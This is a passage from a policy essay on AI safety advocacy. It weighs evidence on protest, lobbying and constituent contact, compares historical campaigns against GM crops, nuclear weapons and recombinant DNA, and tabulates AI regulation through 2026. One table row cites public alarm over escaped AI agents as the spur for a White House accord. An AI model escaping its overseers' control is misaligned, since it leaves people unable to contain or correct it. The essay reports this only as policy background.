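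Elmore was travelling to Washington that week to prepare for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. She landed to questions about a man she had never heard of. She had a good answer about Stop AI because she had already expelled its founders, but she had less control over a public server run by a different PauseAI organisation. Stop AI has since had trouble making clear who belongs to it. It announced in April that it had removed Reichstadter in 2025, yet he was at its November blockade with a megaphone, introducing himself as a co-founder.

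### Opinion after the attacks

No published survey seems to measure how either event changed people's views. The New Republic cited Gallup polls and Stanford University figures published around the time of the Altman attack, but the data predate it. SoylentNews described a generational split in online comments, with older users mostly sympathetic to Altman and many younger ones cheering the attacker. People who comment on such posts don't represent their generation, so this can't show how common either reaction was.

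Later polls at least show no collapse in concern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that in September 2026 most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. On 2 October, International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported a poll in which over 90% thought it at least somewhat important for the country to set guardrails for AI. By then people had also heard about the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, which could have hidden any damage from April.

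These polls asked about AI, whereas the radical flank effect concerns organisations. Support for regulation could have held up while members of Congress became less willing to meet PauseAI US. Testing for the effect would take something like the Just Stop Oil panel, with the same people rating named AI groups at regular intervals, so that researchers had a baseline before an attack. Lubrano expects anti-AI violence to become more common, and vandals broke windows at Mila, a Canadian AI institute, in September.

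## What lobbying and letters from voters achieve

Reformers depend on meetings with politicians and officials, and movement-builders organise voters partly to influence politicians. The effect of meetings is as hard to measure as the effect of marches. Lobbyists often visit legislators who already agree with them, so a helpful vote afterwards is weak evidence that the meeting worked.

### Money and the status quo

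Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 American lobbying issues from 1999 to 2002, chosen at random so that famous victories would not dominate. According to AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block*, they added up each group's members, staff, budget, hired lobbyists and political spending. They then recorded which groups got what they wanted.

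About 60% of the lobbying campaigns studied failed to change policy. Each side's resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, according to the publisher's summary on Chicago Reference.

Companies can still benefit from lobbying. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that the two sides' total spending tends to cancel out, but that a few long-established groups at the top still get much of what they want. Those groups often got the policies they wanted years ago and now only have to defend them. A company that likes the current rules likewise gets what it wants if they stay the same.

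In AI policy, legislative inertia helps the companies that oppose regulation. Congress has passed no limit on how powerful an AI system may be, so these companies only need delay, while their opponents have to get a bill through both chambers and past the president. Once a law passes, inertia helps its supporters instead. SB 53 is now law in California, and anyone who wants a federal law to suspend it faces the same obstacles in Washington. This supports the reformers' view that a modest law is worth having early.

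The study covered only subjects that lobbyists were already working on. In its review of the book, the Cato Institute notes that money does not bring victory but does guarantee participation, and that the problems of the poor were missing from the agenda. Until recently, catastrophic AI risk was largely missing too. Getting the subject into a draft, as CeSIA did at UNESCO, may therefore matter more than a count of victories suggests.

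### Whose preferences become law

According to The Journalist's Resource, Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) compared what average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups wanted on 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 with what the US government did. Affluent people and business groups had substantial independent influence on policy, while average citizens and mass-membership groups had little or none.

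Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. Support for slowing or stopping AI development is now also about 80%, so if that pattern holds, its supporters are more likely than not to be disappointed. The finding about mass-membership groups is more discouraging for movement-builders, because PauseAI hopes to become such a group.

The main criticism of Gilens and Page's study, made by Bashir (2015), is that its statistical test can make ordinary citizens look less influential than they are. Average and affluent Americans usually want the same things. If they agree on nine questions out of ten, researchers cannot tell from the government's decisions on those nine which group it is following. The answer then depends on the tenth, where a small error in a poll can change the result. Average citizens also get what they want whenever affluent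 people want it too, but Gilens and Page do not count that as influence.

The figures also average together issues that voters had barely heard of and issues that decided elections. An organiser who can turn AI from an obscure issue into one that decides elections might achieve more than the average suggests.

### What donors get

Campaign donations might buy access even if they do not buy votes. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman tested this with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The organisation told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and described them to the rest simply as constituents.

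Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their office knew the visitors were donors. These were ordinary donors without famous surnames or huge gifts, and Kalla and Broockman think big donors can probably get a hearing much more easily. Offices were chosen at random to be told about the donations, so this is strong evidence that donating increases access to officials. The experiment did not test whether the visitors changed anybody's mind.

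Some people who worry about AI can now use the same advantage. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety supporters were putting large sums into political races by October 2026. But ControlAI got meetings in Britain without that advantage.

Meetings with legislators may change less than lobbyists hope. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures that found no effect. The experiments could have missed a small effect because legislatures have few members. They are also weak evidence about other methods, such as the memos that Segerie writes for ministers' advisers or help with drafting a clause. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a good briefing will win a vote. ControlAI won signatures after its briefings, but it had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the briefings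 made the difference. It could create one by choosing at random which of the remaining MPs to approach first.

### Emails and calls from voters

The evidence for contact from constituents is more encouraging. Daniel Bergan studied a campaign in New Hampshire in which constituents emailed state legislators in support of smoke-free workplaces. He later wrote in *Contacting your legislator* that the emails raised support in the important votes by an estimated 20 percentage points. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) tested the idea again in Michigan by randomly assigning some legislators to hear from constituents about a particular bill and leaving the others as a control group. Contact raised the chance that a legislator would support the bill by about 12 percentage points.

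*Writing your representatives*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, reports that both results were too large to be likely by chance and concludes, with weak to moderate confidence, that such campaigns are very good value for money. The size of the effect is less certain. Michigan has only 148 state legislators. If researchers divided them into two equal groups, and about 70% would have backed a bill anyway, luck alone would typically produce a gap of seven or eight percentage points between the groups. Adjusting for each member's party would narrow this somewhat, but the true effect could still be much smaller or larger than 12 points.

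Letters and emails from voters may have less effect in Congress than in a state legislature. A New Hampshire state representative has about 3,500 constituents and might remember a handful of emails, while a member of the US House has about 760,000 and staff who sort the mail. On AI, members of Congress will also weigh pressure from the industry, their party and the president.

In a direct comparison, former Missouri state senator Jeff Smith found that campaign contributions had no statistically significant effect on policy, while contacts from constituents seemed to have a substantial one. This agrees with the experiments, but the effect of donations is hard to isolate because donors often give to politicians who already share their views.

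Emails from the public won ControlAI very few signatures in Britain, but MPs could ignore those emails without casting an awkward vote, whereas the volunteers in New Hampshire and Michigan were writing about a bill that was coming up for a vote. PauseAI's one-minute emails will probably do most good in the weeks before a committee or a full chamber makes a decision, so organisers need insiders to tell them when that will be.

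In 2018, 23% of Americans said they had contacted a politician in the past year. Page, an economist, points out that the mix of people who do so could strongly affect what governments decide. If only software engineers write about AI, a representative may conclude that no one else is worried about it. Bergan advises people who contact legislators to cite their sources, which is easier to do in a letter than in an email largely written by a tool.

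### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper tried to explain why organised business wins some fights easily and loses others. He compared the rules on corporate control in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules decide, for example, how easily one company can take over another whose managers object. They generally came out as business leaders wanted, according to *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of the book on the blog Understanding Society.

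Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for issues few voters care about, such as takeover rules. A politician gains nothing at an election by mastering these rules. Managers know them thoroughly and can afford good lobbyists, and legislators tend to defer to them. Culpepper thinks this deference and lobbying help managers more than campaign donations do.

Politics becomes noisy when many voters start to care about an issue. Politicians then have a reason to learn the subject and to oppose business in public. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes Culpepper: "business power goes down as political salience goes up". His example of a noisy issue is executive pay.

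Mark Smith examined well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a big spender on lobbying, took a position, and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. One reason, according to American Affairs, is that the issues that unite business are often the ones voters notice. This may also help reconcile Smith's result with Gilens and Page's, since business can have great influence overall and still lose the fights that people follow.

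Recent AI politics roughly fits the theory. In 2025, the Senate rejected a proposal to ban state AI laws after it attracted public opposition. Companies have done better where the public pays less attention, such as in writing their own safety policies.

### When AI becomes an election issue

AI has become a much more prominent political issue. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives the figure as 56%. That is much higher than the 4 in 10 registered voters who made AI laws a top priority in an AP-NORC poll that autumn, but NBC asked about AI and data centres together, so someone angry about an electricity bill could easily have said yes.

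If Culpepper is right, companies should now find it harder to get their way on issues voters have heard of. A legislator who used to accept OpenAI's argument that testing rules were unnecessary may now think that disagreeing will win votes. This should help supporters of a pause or a ban most, because those demands are simple enough for voters to follow.

Public attention could hurt reformers, however, because they use many of the same methods as business. CeSIA gets its wording into official documents because it knows the subject and few outsiders are watching. Culpepper later described populism as "high-volume, low-content noisy politics", and argued that attacks on experts and elites turn the usual strengths of business into weaknesses. AI safety specialists have similar strengths, and many have worked at the companies they want to regulate. A minister facing angry voters might drop a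 careful testing standard for something that looks tougher, such as a ban on one unpopular product.

Public pressure can also focus on the wrong AI issue, such as electricity prices. Some candidates may say nothing about AI, and Leicht writes in *The Flood* that high-profile spending by the industry has already had this effect.

Private lobbying still shapes much of the content of laws that attract wide public attention. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) alleges that during talks on the Kids Online Safety Act, a well-known bill, Meta privately tried to insert immunity from lawsuits over child safety and privacy. Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics, so Meta would no doubt describe this differently. But the example shows how a company can accept a popular bill and still gain a great deal from one paragraph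 in it. An AI testing law would have many paragraphs that matter this much, including those that define a powerful model and set the penalty for failing a test.

Officials would then write the detailed rules, probably after most voters had turned to other issues. A movement can help make a law possible, but a safety group without lawyers and technical staff would be badly placed to influence those rules. Lau and colleagues also reported that some incoming Democratic committee chairs are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees.

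### What the two sides spend

In the first half of 2026, 11 of the largest technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying the US government, 10% more than a year earlier. Issue One also counted 324 lobbyists working for six of the companies in the second quarter. In 2025, 3,570 lobbyists worked on AI issues in Washington across all clients, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reported that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year.

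The latest company filings cover July to September 2026. The table lists them alongside the most recent totals for two safety groups, which cover much longer periods.

| Organisation | Period | Reported federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | July–September 2026 | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $1.53 million |
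| Americans for Responsible Innovation | April 2024–January 2026 | $2.81 million |
| Center for AI Policy | December 2023–March 2025 | $0.48 million |

The Meta figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The next three come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and add up to $5.79 million. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the same companies' total at about $7.5 million, up 61% in a year. Infobae attributes the gap between the two totals to differences in accounting for lobbying.

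Americans for Responsible Innovation's lobbying spending averages about $400,000 a quarter, based on a total from Legis1, which tracks lobbying. Meta spends nearly 15 times as much. The Center for AI Policy's figure comes from a separate Legis1 report.

The comparison exaggerates the industry's advantage in one respect, because Meta also lobbies on children's safety, competition and much else that has little to do with catastrophic AI risk. It also omits activity on both sides, since US federal filings don't cover ControlAI's briefings in Britain or lobbying in the states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other.

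The companies do not all want the same thing. Some favour more oversight, as POGO notes. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic lobbied in the spring on subjects including export controls and AI safety standards. Nvidia, which sells the chips that export controls restrict, also lobbied on those controls in the third quarter. Federal filings list the subjects lobbied on but usually not the positions taken, so nobody can add up the money for and against a particular AI rule. When a rich company and a small safety group want the same clause, the group's budget is a poor guide to its chances. This may be one reason Baumgartner and colleagues found such a weak link between money and success.

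Safety groups may soon have much more to spend. Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich when their employers go public, and some of them care a great deal about AI safety. He worries that only a handful of Washington organisations are ready to use their donations, and that spending too visibly through a few groups would provoke a backlash. The studies of lobbying suggest another reason to spread the money out. Ten more lobbyists asking for meetings would probably change few votes, while the same salaries could pay people to organise voters before a vote and to follow a law's details after it passes.

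## Earlier campaigns to restrict a technology

The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops is a clear example of protesters helping to win something like a pause on a profitable technology. The crops, whose genes scientists alter in the laboratory, began arriving in Europe in 1996. Three years later, governments stopped approving new ones, even though the biotechnology industry had far more money than its opponents.

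### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Environmental groups had questioned GM crops since the 1980s, when most Europeans had never heard of them. In 1996 the crisis over mad cow disease weakened trust in food safety, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Neither event involved GM food, but newspapers began to cover genetic engineering more often and more critically. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM products rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

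Most of the protests were small. Activists dressed as superheroes took over offices of Monsanto, an American seed company. Others blocked ships or secretly destroyed trial crops. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets and pressed supermarkets to stop using GM ingredients. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, did so in March 1998, and other big European supermarkets followed by the spring of 1999. The supermarkets probably gave up little, because GM ingredients offered shoppers no obvious benefit. Murphy and Levidow describe the halt in approvals that followed as an attempt by politicians to regain control.

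A few governments had already defied the EU over GM crops. A 1990 EU law required companies to get approval before releasing a GM crop. When the EU approved a maize made by the Swiss company Novartis, Austria, Luxembourg and Italy banned it anyway. EU scientific committees found the Austrian and Luxembourg bans unjustified, but ministers from the member states would not lift them, according to *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU* (Tiberghien and Papic, 2006). In June 1999 Greece, France and several allies got environment ministers to stop approving new products until stricter rules on safety and labelling were ready.

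The EU later denied that it had ever imposed a moratorium. After complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, a World Trade Organization panel ruled that it had, and found undue delays for 24 of the 27 products in dispute (WTO (2006)).

Europe's opponents of GM crops could stop new products without passing a ban, because companies needed permission and a handful of governments could block it by withholding their votes. American AI companies can generally release a model without permission, so delay helps them. A licensing law would put AI campaigners in roughly the position of Europe's GM opponents in 1999, which is a good reason to value licensing even for people who would prefer a ban.

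On 19 May 2004 the EU approved an insect-resistant sweet corn, its first new GM product since mid-1998, as Scott reported in *Euro GM moratorium ends*. By then the EU had adopted the strictest labelling rules in the world. The Scientist's *Dramatic reduction in GM crop trials* reported that GM field trials in the EU had fallen by almost 80% since 1998, partly because of confusion over the law. In 2018 European farmers grew roughly 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, while American farmers grew more than 70 million. The European Parliament loosened the rules in June 2026, but only for plants with small changes that ordinary breeding could have produced, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels, bans in organic production*.

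The restrictions had powerful opponents, including the US government, biotechnology companies and Europe's largest farming organisations. An American industry representative claimed the moratorium had cost US farmers more than $1 billion, according to The Scientist's *Trade dispute over GMOs reignites*.

Tiberghien and Papic reject the theory that Europe was simply protecting its own producers, citing the farmers' and companies' opposition. They also doubt that European food culture explains the moratorium, because France was among the EU's most pro-GM countries until 1998 or 1999 and then led the opposition to GM crops. Mad cow disease cannot be the whole explanation either, since campaigns in Denmark, Austria and Germany began before that crisis. They put more weight on the EU's divided institutions, which gave outsiders many places to apply pressure. Green parties, some of which were in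 government, also took up the cause. The same protests would probably have achieved less in a country with a single regulator and no sympathetic ministers.

Winning a restriction does not show that it was wise. Pew Charitable Trusts notes that the EU approved no new GM foods or crops between 1998 and 2004 despite a general scientific consensus that they were safe.

### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze involved far more people but won less from the government it was lobbying. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, published a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" with several peace groups. They wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Both countries would stop together, so opponents could not easily call the idea surrender.

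Forsberg helped write a four-year plan in which activists would win over peace groups, then large national organisations and the wider public, before bringing the nuclear freeze into elections. The people who met in 1981 to found the national campaign expected the government's response to depend mainly on public support, according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*.

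Public support for the nuclear freeze grew faster than its organisers had planned. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, puts the crowd at a rally in New York on 12 June 1982 at nearly a million, while The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War* puts it at 750,000. By either estimate, it was the largest political demonstration in the country's history up to then. That year ten states voted on the freeze, and nine approved it. Including city and county votes, about a third of the American electorate could vote on the question. Polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour.

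Members of Congress introduced freeze resolutions in March 1982, well before the campaign's leaders had intended to seek one. Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield wanted to freeze weapons at once. Senators who disliked an immediate freeze, including Henry Jackson and John Warner, proposed a similar-sounding alternative: a freeze at equal and much lower levels, which the two countries would first have had to negotiate (Congressional Research Service, 1982). In August the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with a call for reductions (Voteview, *97th Congress > House > Vote 590*, 1982).

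The House passed a freeze resolution on 4 May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, after accepting many amendments. Under these, as summarised in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983), the United States could go on modernising and deploying weapons until there was an agreement with the Soviet Union, and could replace old weapons one for one even under a freeze. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that the resolution was non-binding and that any freeze would lapse unless reductions followed within a set time. President Reagan still refused to support it, calling the text ambiguous and inconsistent in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1983). The Senate rejected a similar resolution.

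A member of the House could therefore tell voters that she had backed the freeze while the arms build-up continued. Supporters of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could face the same tactic. An exemption for "updating" existing AI models, for example, might weaken a pause as much as one-for-one replacement weakened the freeze.

The White House also fought the movement directly. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, ran a group of officials from several departments who travelled the country arguing against a freeze. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, but the FBI found that the Soviet Union did not control it. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, found that the president's staff hoped to use the abortion issue to separate Catholic supporters of the freeze from secular peace activists. In March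 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield in space, giving him his own answer to the fear of nuclear war. The Democrats adopted the freeze in 1984, and Reagan easily won re-election that year.

Wittner thinks the movement won anyway, a few years late. In April 1982, shortly after the first freeze resolutions, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war could not be won. In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, met Western peace activists and took some of their advice. In 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, and by the early 1990s both had stopped testing and deploying new nuclear weapons.

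Peterson objects that the movement lost strength before the 1984 election and failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term, when he signed the treaty. Reagan had also favoured abolishing nuclear weapons as early as 1945, so he may not have needed protesters to persuade him. Conservatives credit his military build-up with forcing the Soviet Union to agree to terms, although The Nation cites research in Soviet archives that found no panicked response to the build-up.

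The treaty's history supports part of each account. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, a proposal known as the zero option. His aide Michael Deaver later called it "our response to the antinuke people", according to The Nation. Peterson writes that the official behind the offer expected the Soviet Union to refuse and wanted to win a propaganda battle. Gorbachev eventually agreed to a treaty based on it. Protest may therefore have helped prompt the offer, which became a serious proposal only when the Soviet leadership changed.

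Many writers who credit the movement also took part in it. One of them, David Cortright, a former leader of the disarmament group SANE, accepts in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (2022) that the House resolution did nothing to restrain the build-up. He points instead to two narrower efforts. Congress voted to cut off money for nuclear tests after years of lobbying, and a parallel campaign helped reduce the planned number of MX missiles, a new long-range weapon, from 200 to 50. These claims are easier to believe than claims about what changed Reagan's mind, because Congress controlled the money and held recorded votes on it.

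### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

Scientists restricted recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, before most people had heard of it. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and a small group of colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to hold off on certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the dangers. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

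The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, where AI researchers also met in 2017. About 150 scientists attended, along with some lawyers. As *Asilomar Goes Underground* explains, they discussed the conditions under which research should proceed, not whether it should. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based largely on their conclusions. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and required precautions for others. Within two years, Berg's group had obtained roughly what it asked for.

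The NIH could enforce its recombinant DNA rules by withdrawing grants. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes the rules as binding on NIH-funded research, though they also influenced private companies. AI companies get most of their money from investors, so a government would need a law to control them. The researchers of 1974 also had less to lose. Grace notes in a case study of Asilomar that the technology was only a few years old. Genentech, which pioneered its commercial use, was not founded until 1976.

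Public pressure came later and began locally. When Harvard planned a high-containment laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the mayor warned, according to Time's *Doomsday*, that "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". Harvard and MIT paused their riskier experiments while eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the city council let the work resume under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

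Campaigners for wider laws had less success. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but the governor vetoed it after furious lobbying by biologists. A national bill sponsored by Edward Kennedy died in a House committee, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, supported the moratorium but came to regret it and campaigned against any legislation. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s as scientists understood the risks better.

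Scientists often present Asilomar as proof that they can govern themselves. *Pathogen Security* says that scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting first. *Governing with public engagement* observes that Berg and other organisers tell the story partly to show that scientists take responsibility for their discoveries. Critics object that a small group of experts settled a question that affected everyone.

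The New York veto suggests that lobbying did as much as the scientists' restraint to prevent laws. Reformers can fairly cite Asilomar to show that insiders can produce detailed rules quickly. But that restraint also gave the scientists an argument against legislation, and in 2023 critics of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy feared the policy would be used the same way.

### Abolition and human cloning

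British campaigners against slavery, among them former slaves, lawyers and members of Parliament, tried to persuade both Parliament and the public. Their campaign is a good example of insiders and outsiders helping each other. The Committee for the Abolition of the Slave Trade formed in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Abolishing slavery fully took about three more decades. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told Transformer that the campaign should give AI campaigners hope, because slavery was "deeply embedded in the economy" and very costly to end. But banning the trade alone took twenty years, which is too long for someone who expects superintelligence by 2030.

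After Dolly the sheep was cloned, many countries banned cloning to produce human babies, although no mass movement had demanded it. Da Rui and Fournes attribute the bans to how little companies and governments gave up by accepting them. Human cloning also disgusted many people, so politicians risked little by opposing it. A restriction may not need organised support when hardly anyone powerful would lose from it.

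### How far the cases resemble AI

The table gives a rough idea of how long each of the other four campaigns took.

| Campaign | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Berg's letter, July 1974 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 2 years |
| GM crops in Europe | First EU approvals, 1996 | Halt on new approvals, June 1999 | 3 years |
| Nuclear freeze | Forsberg's "Call", April 1980 | Missile treaty, 1987 | 7 years |
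| British slave trade | Abolition committee, 1787 | Ban on the trade, 1807 | 20 years |

The starting dates are debatable. Some European activists had worked against GM crops for over a decade before 1999, so the three-year figure covers only the period after the products arrived and the public became alarmed. PauseAI's leaders would say that this supports their plan to organise before a crisis. The 1987 treaty was also much narrower than a freeze, and it is unclear how much the movement contributed to it.

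The GM seed industry sold about $2.3 billion of seed worldwide in 1999 and still lost in Europe, which suggests that commercial stakes matter less than one might expect. But AI is a far larger business. IBTimes UK put Anthropic's value at $1.7 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026. Many people also use AI every day, whereas few shoppers would have missed GM soya. Campaigners can answer that a pause on training new models would leave existing ones available, but companies would have a strong incentive to obscure the difference between pausing training and taking away current models.

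The AI industry also has no close equivalent of the supermarkets. The supermarket chain Iceland could drop GM ingredients without Monsanto's agreement. A business that stopped buying AI services would put some pressure on the companies that sell them, but those companies have built models at a loss for years, so a temporary loss of customers may matter less to them.

Rivalry between states is probably the most important difference. Europe could restrict GM crops alone and accept a trade dispute with the United States, and American biologists could follow their own guidelines without a treaty. The nuclear freeze required two hostile governments to stop together, as an international AI pause would, and it made little progress with the Soviet Union until Gorbachev took power. It is therefore the most useful comparison for a pause by treaty, but a discouraging one. Supporters of a treaty need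 to find out what Chinese leaders might accept, as well as organise American voters.

Fear of possible harm was enough to bring restrictions on recombinant DNA in 1974 and GM food in 1999, though nobody could point to people harmed by either. These cases count against the assumption, common among AI campaigners, that they need a disaster to get strong rules. AI already has incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, that are at least connected to the danger campaigners describe, whereas mad cow disease was unrelated to GM crops.

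The two biological cases also differ in what happened once experts were reassured. The NIH relaxed its rules within a few years, while Europe kept strict rules on GM crops for more than two decades. This fits Anton Leicht's warning that popular movements cannot easily change course. However, rules that experts can quickly loosen are also risky if the experts are wrong or work for the companies concerned. People who think AI could kill everyone may reasonably prefer a rule that is hard to remove.

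### Who chooses the examples

Advocates tend to choose the cases that suit them. Wittner ends his history of the nuclear freeze campaign by telling today's disarmament campaigners that popular pressure works, and Berg's colleagues have reasons to remember Asilomar fondly. People can cite the freeze in favour of an AI pause, by pointing to the million people who rallied in Central Park, or against one, by pointing to the amended resolution that followed. Those who favour quiet work can cite the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines and leave out that biologists then helped defeat laws that would have gone further.

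The cases here are also a biased sample, because historians write about campaigns that became famous. Opponents of a technology who failed and left no records do not appear in any comparison. William Gamson's study of American protest groups partly avoided this problem, but those groups were not trying to restrict technologies. A fairer test would list technologies that people tried to stop, whatever the outcome, and count how often the opponents succeeded.

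## What campaigns for AI measures have won so far

Campaigns for AI risk measures are recent, so their failures are as easy to find as their successes. The table lists the main measures since 2023. It also includes a proposal that campaigners defeated, which would have stopped American states from regulating AI.

| Measure | Who pushed from inside | Pressure from outside | Binding? | Position in December 2026 |
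|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (October 2023) | Officials and safety advocates | Public alarm about ChatGPT, little organised campaigning | Partly | Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Safety advocates in regulatory bodies | Later, companies pressed for delay | Yes | In force, but the EU has postponed some duties |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | State senator Scott Wiener | Strong industry opposition | Would have been | The governor vetoed it in 2024 |
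| California's SB 53 (2025) | Wiener and the governor's expert advisers | No mass movement | Yes | Still law |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Assembly member Alex Bores | No mass movement, industry opposition | Yes | Still law |
| Defeat of the ban on state AI laws (July 2025) | A few Republican senators, legal analysts | Governors, conservative broadcasters, children's groups, voters' letters | Not applicable | Congress has passed no replacement |
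| Trump's order on testing (June 2026) | Officials who favoured testing | Letter from more than 60 Trump allies | No | In force, with a secret rulebook |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Company heads and officials | Alarm over escaped AI agents, researchers' warnings | No | First deadlines fall on 31 December |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, with advice from ControlAI | Petitions, endorsements from AI company staff | Would be | In committee |

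Only the European Union and individual states have adopted binding rules that lasted. The US government has so far settled for voluntary ones.

### Early gains

Biden's executive order on AI set up a transparency regime for the most powerful models, and Transformer counts it among the tangible results of working inside government. Because the order had not needed a vote in Congress, Trump was able to cancel it without one on his first day back in office.

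The EU's AI Act was harder to undo, but companies have slowed it down. In July 2025 the heads of several large European companies, including ASML and Airbus, asked the European Commission to delay the Act by two years. A spokesperson answered that "there is no stop on the clock", according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* But an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported.

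High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants. The Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, and those rules matter more for catastrophic risk. The amendment gave companies more time to meet complicated duties, but it also added a ban that voters could easily understand, on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people.

Wiener's first attempt in California, SB 1047, failed. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* notes that large parts of the industry fought the bill hard, although it covered only a very narrow class of models. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, the same month it agreed to voluntary research with the US government's AI Safety Institute.

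After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener then introduced SB 53, which kept the earlier bill's emphasis on transparency and dropped most of its other provisions. This is some evidence that the SB 1047 drafter who thought a milder bill might have survived was right. Segerie usually prefers officials to legislators but makes an exception for Wiener, because one receptive legislator achieved so much.

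New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. In Colorado, Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement based on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

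### The Senate vote of July 2025

Colorado's law would probably have fallen a year earlier if Congress had passed a moratorium on state AI laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed such a moratorium in 2024. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year version as part of Trump's large tax and spending bill. It attracted little notice, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it.

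Ted Cruz of Texas took charge of the provision in the Senate. Budget bills can pass there with a simple majority if their provisions concern money, so he tied the moratorium to federal funding. Only states that held off regulating AI would receive certain subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the measure the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also supported it.

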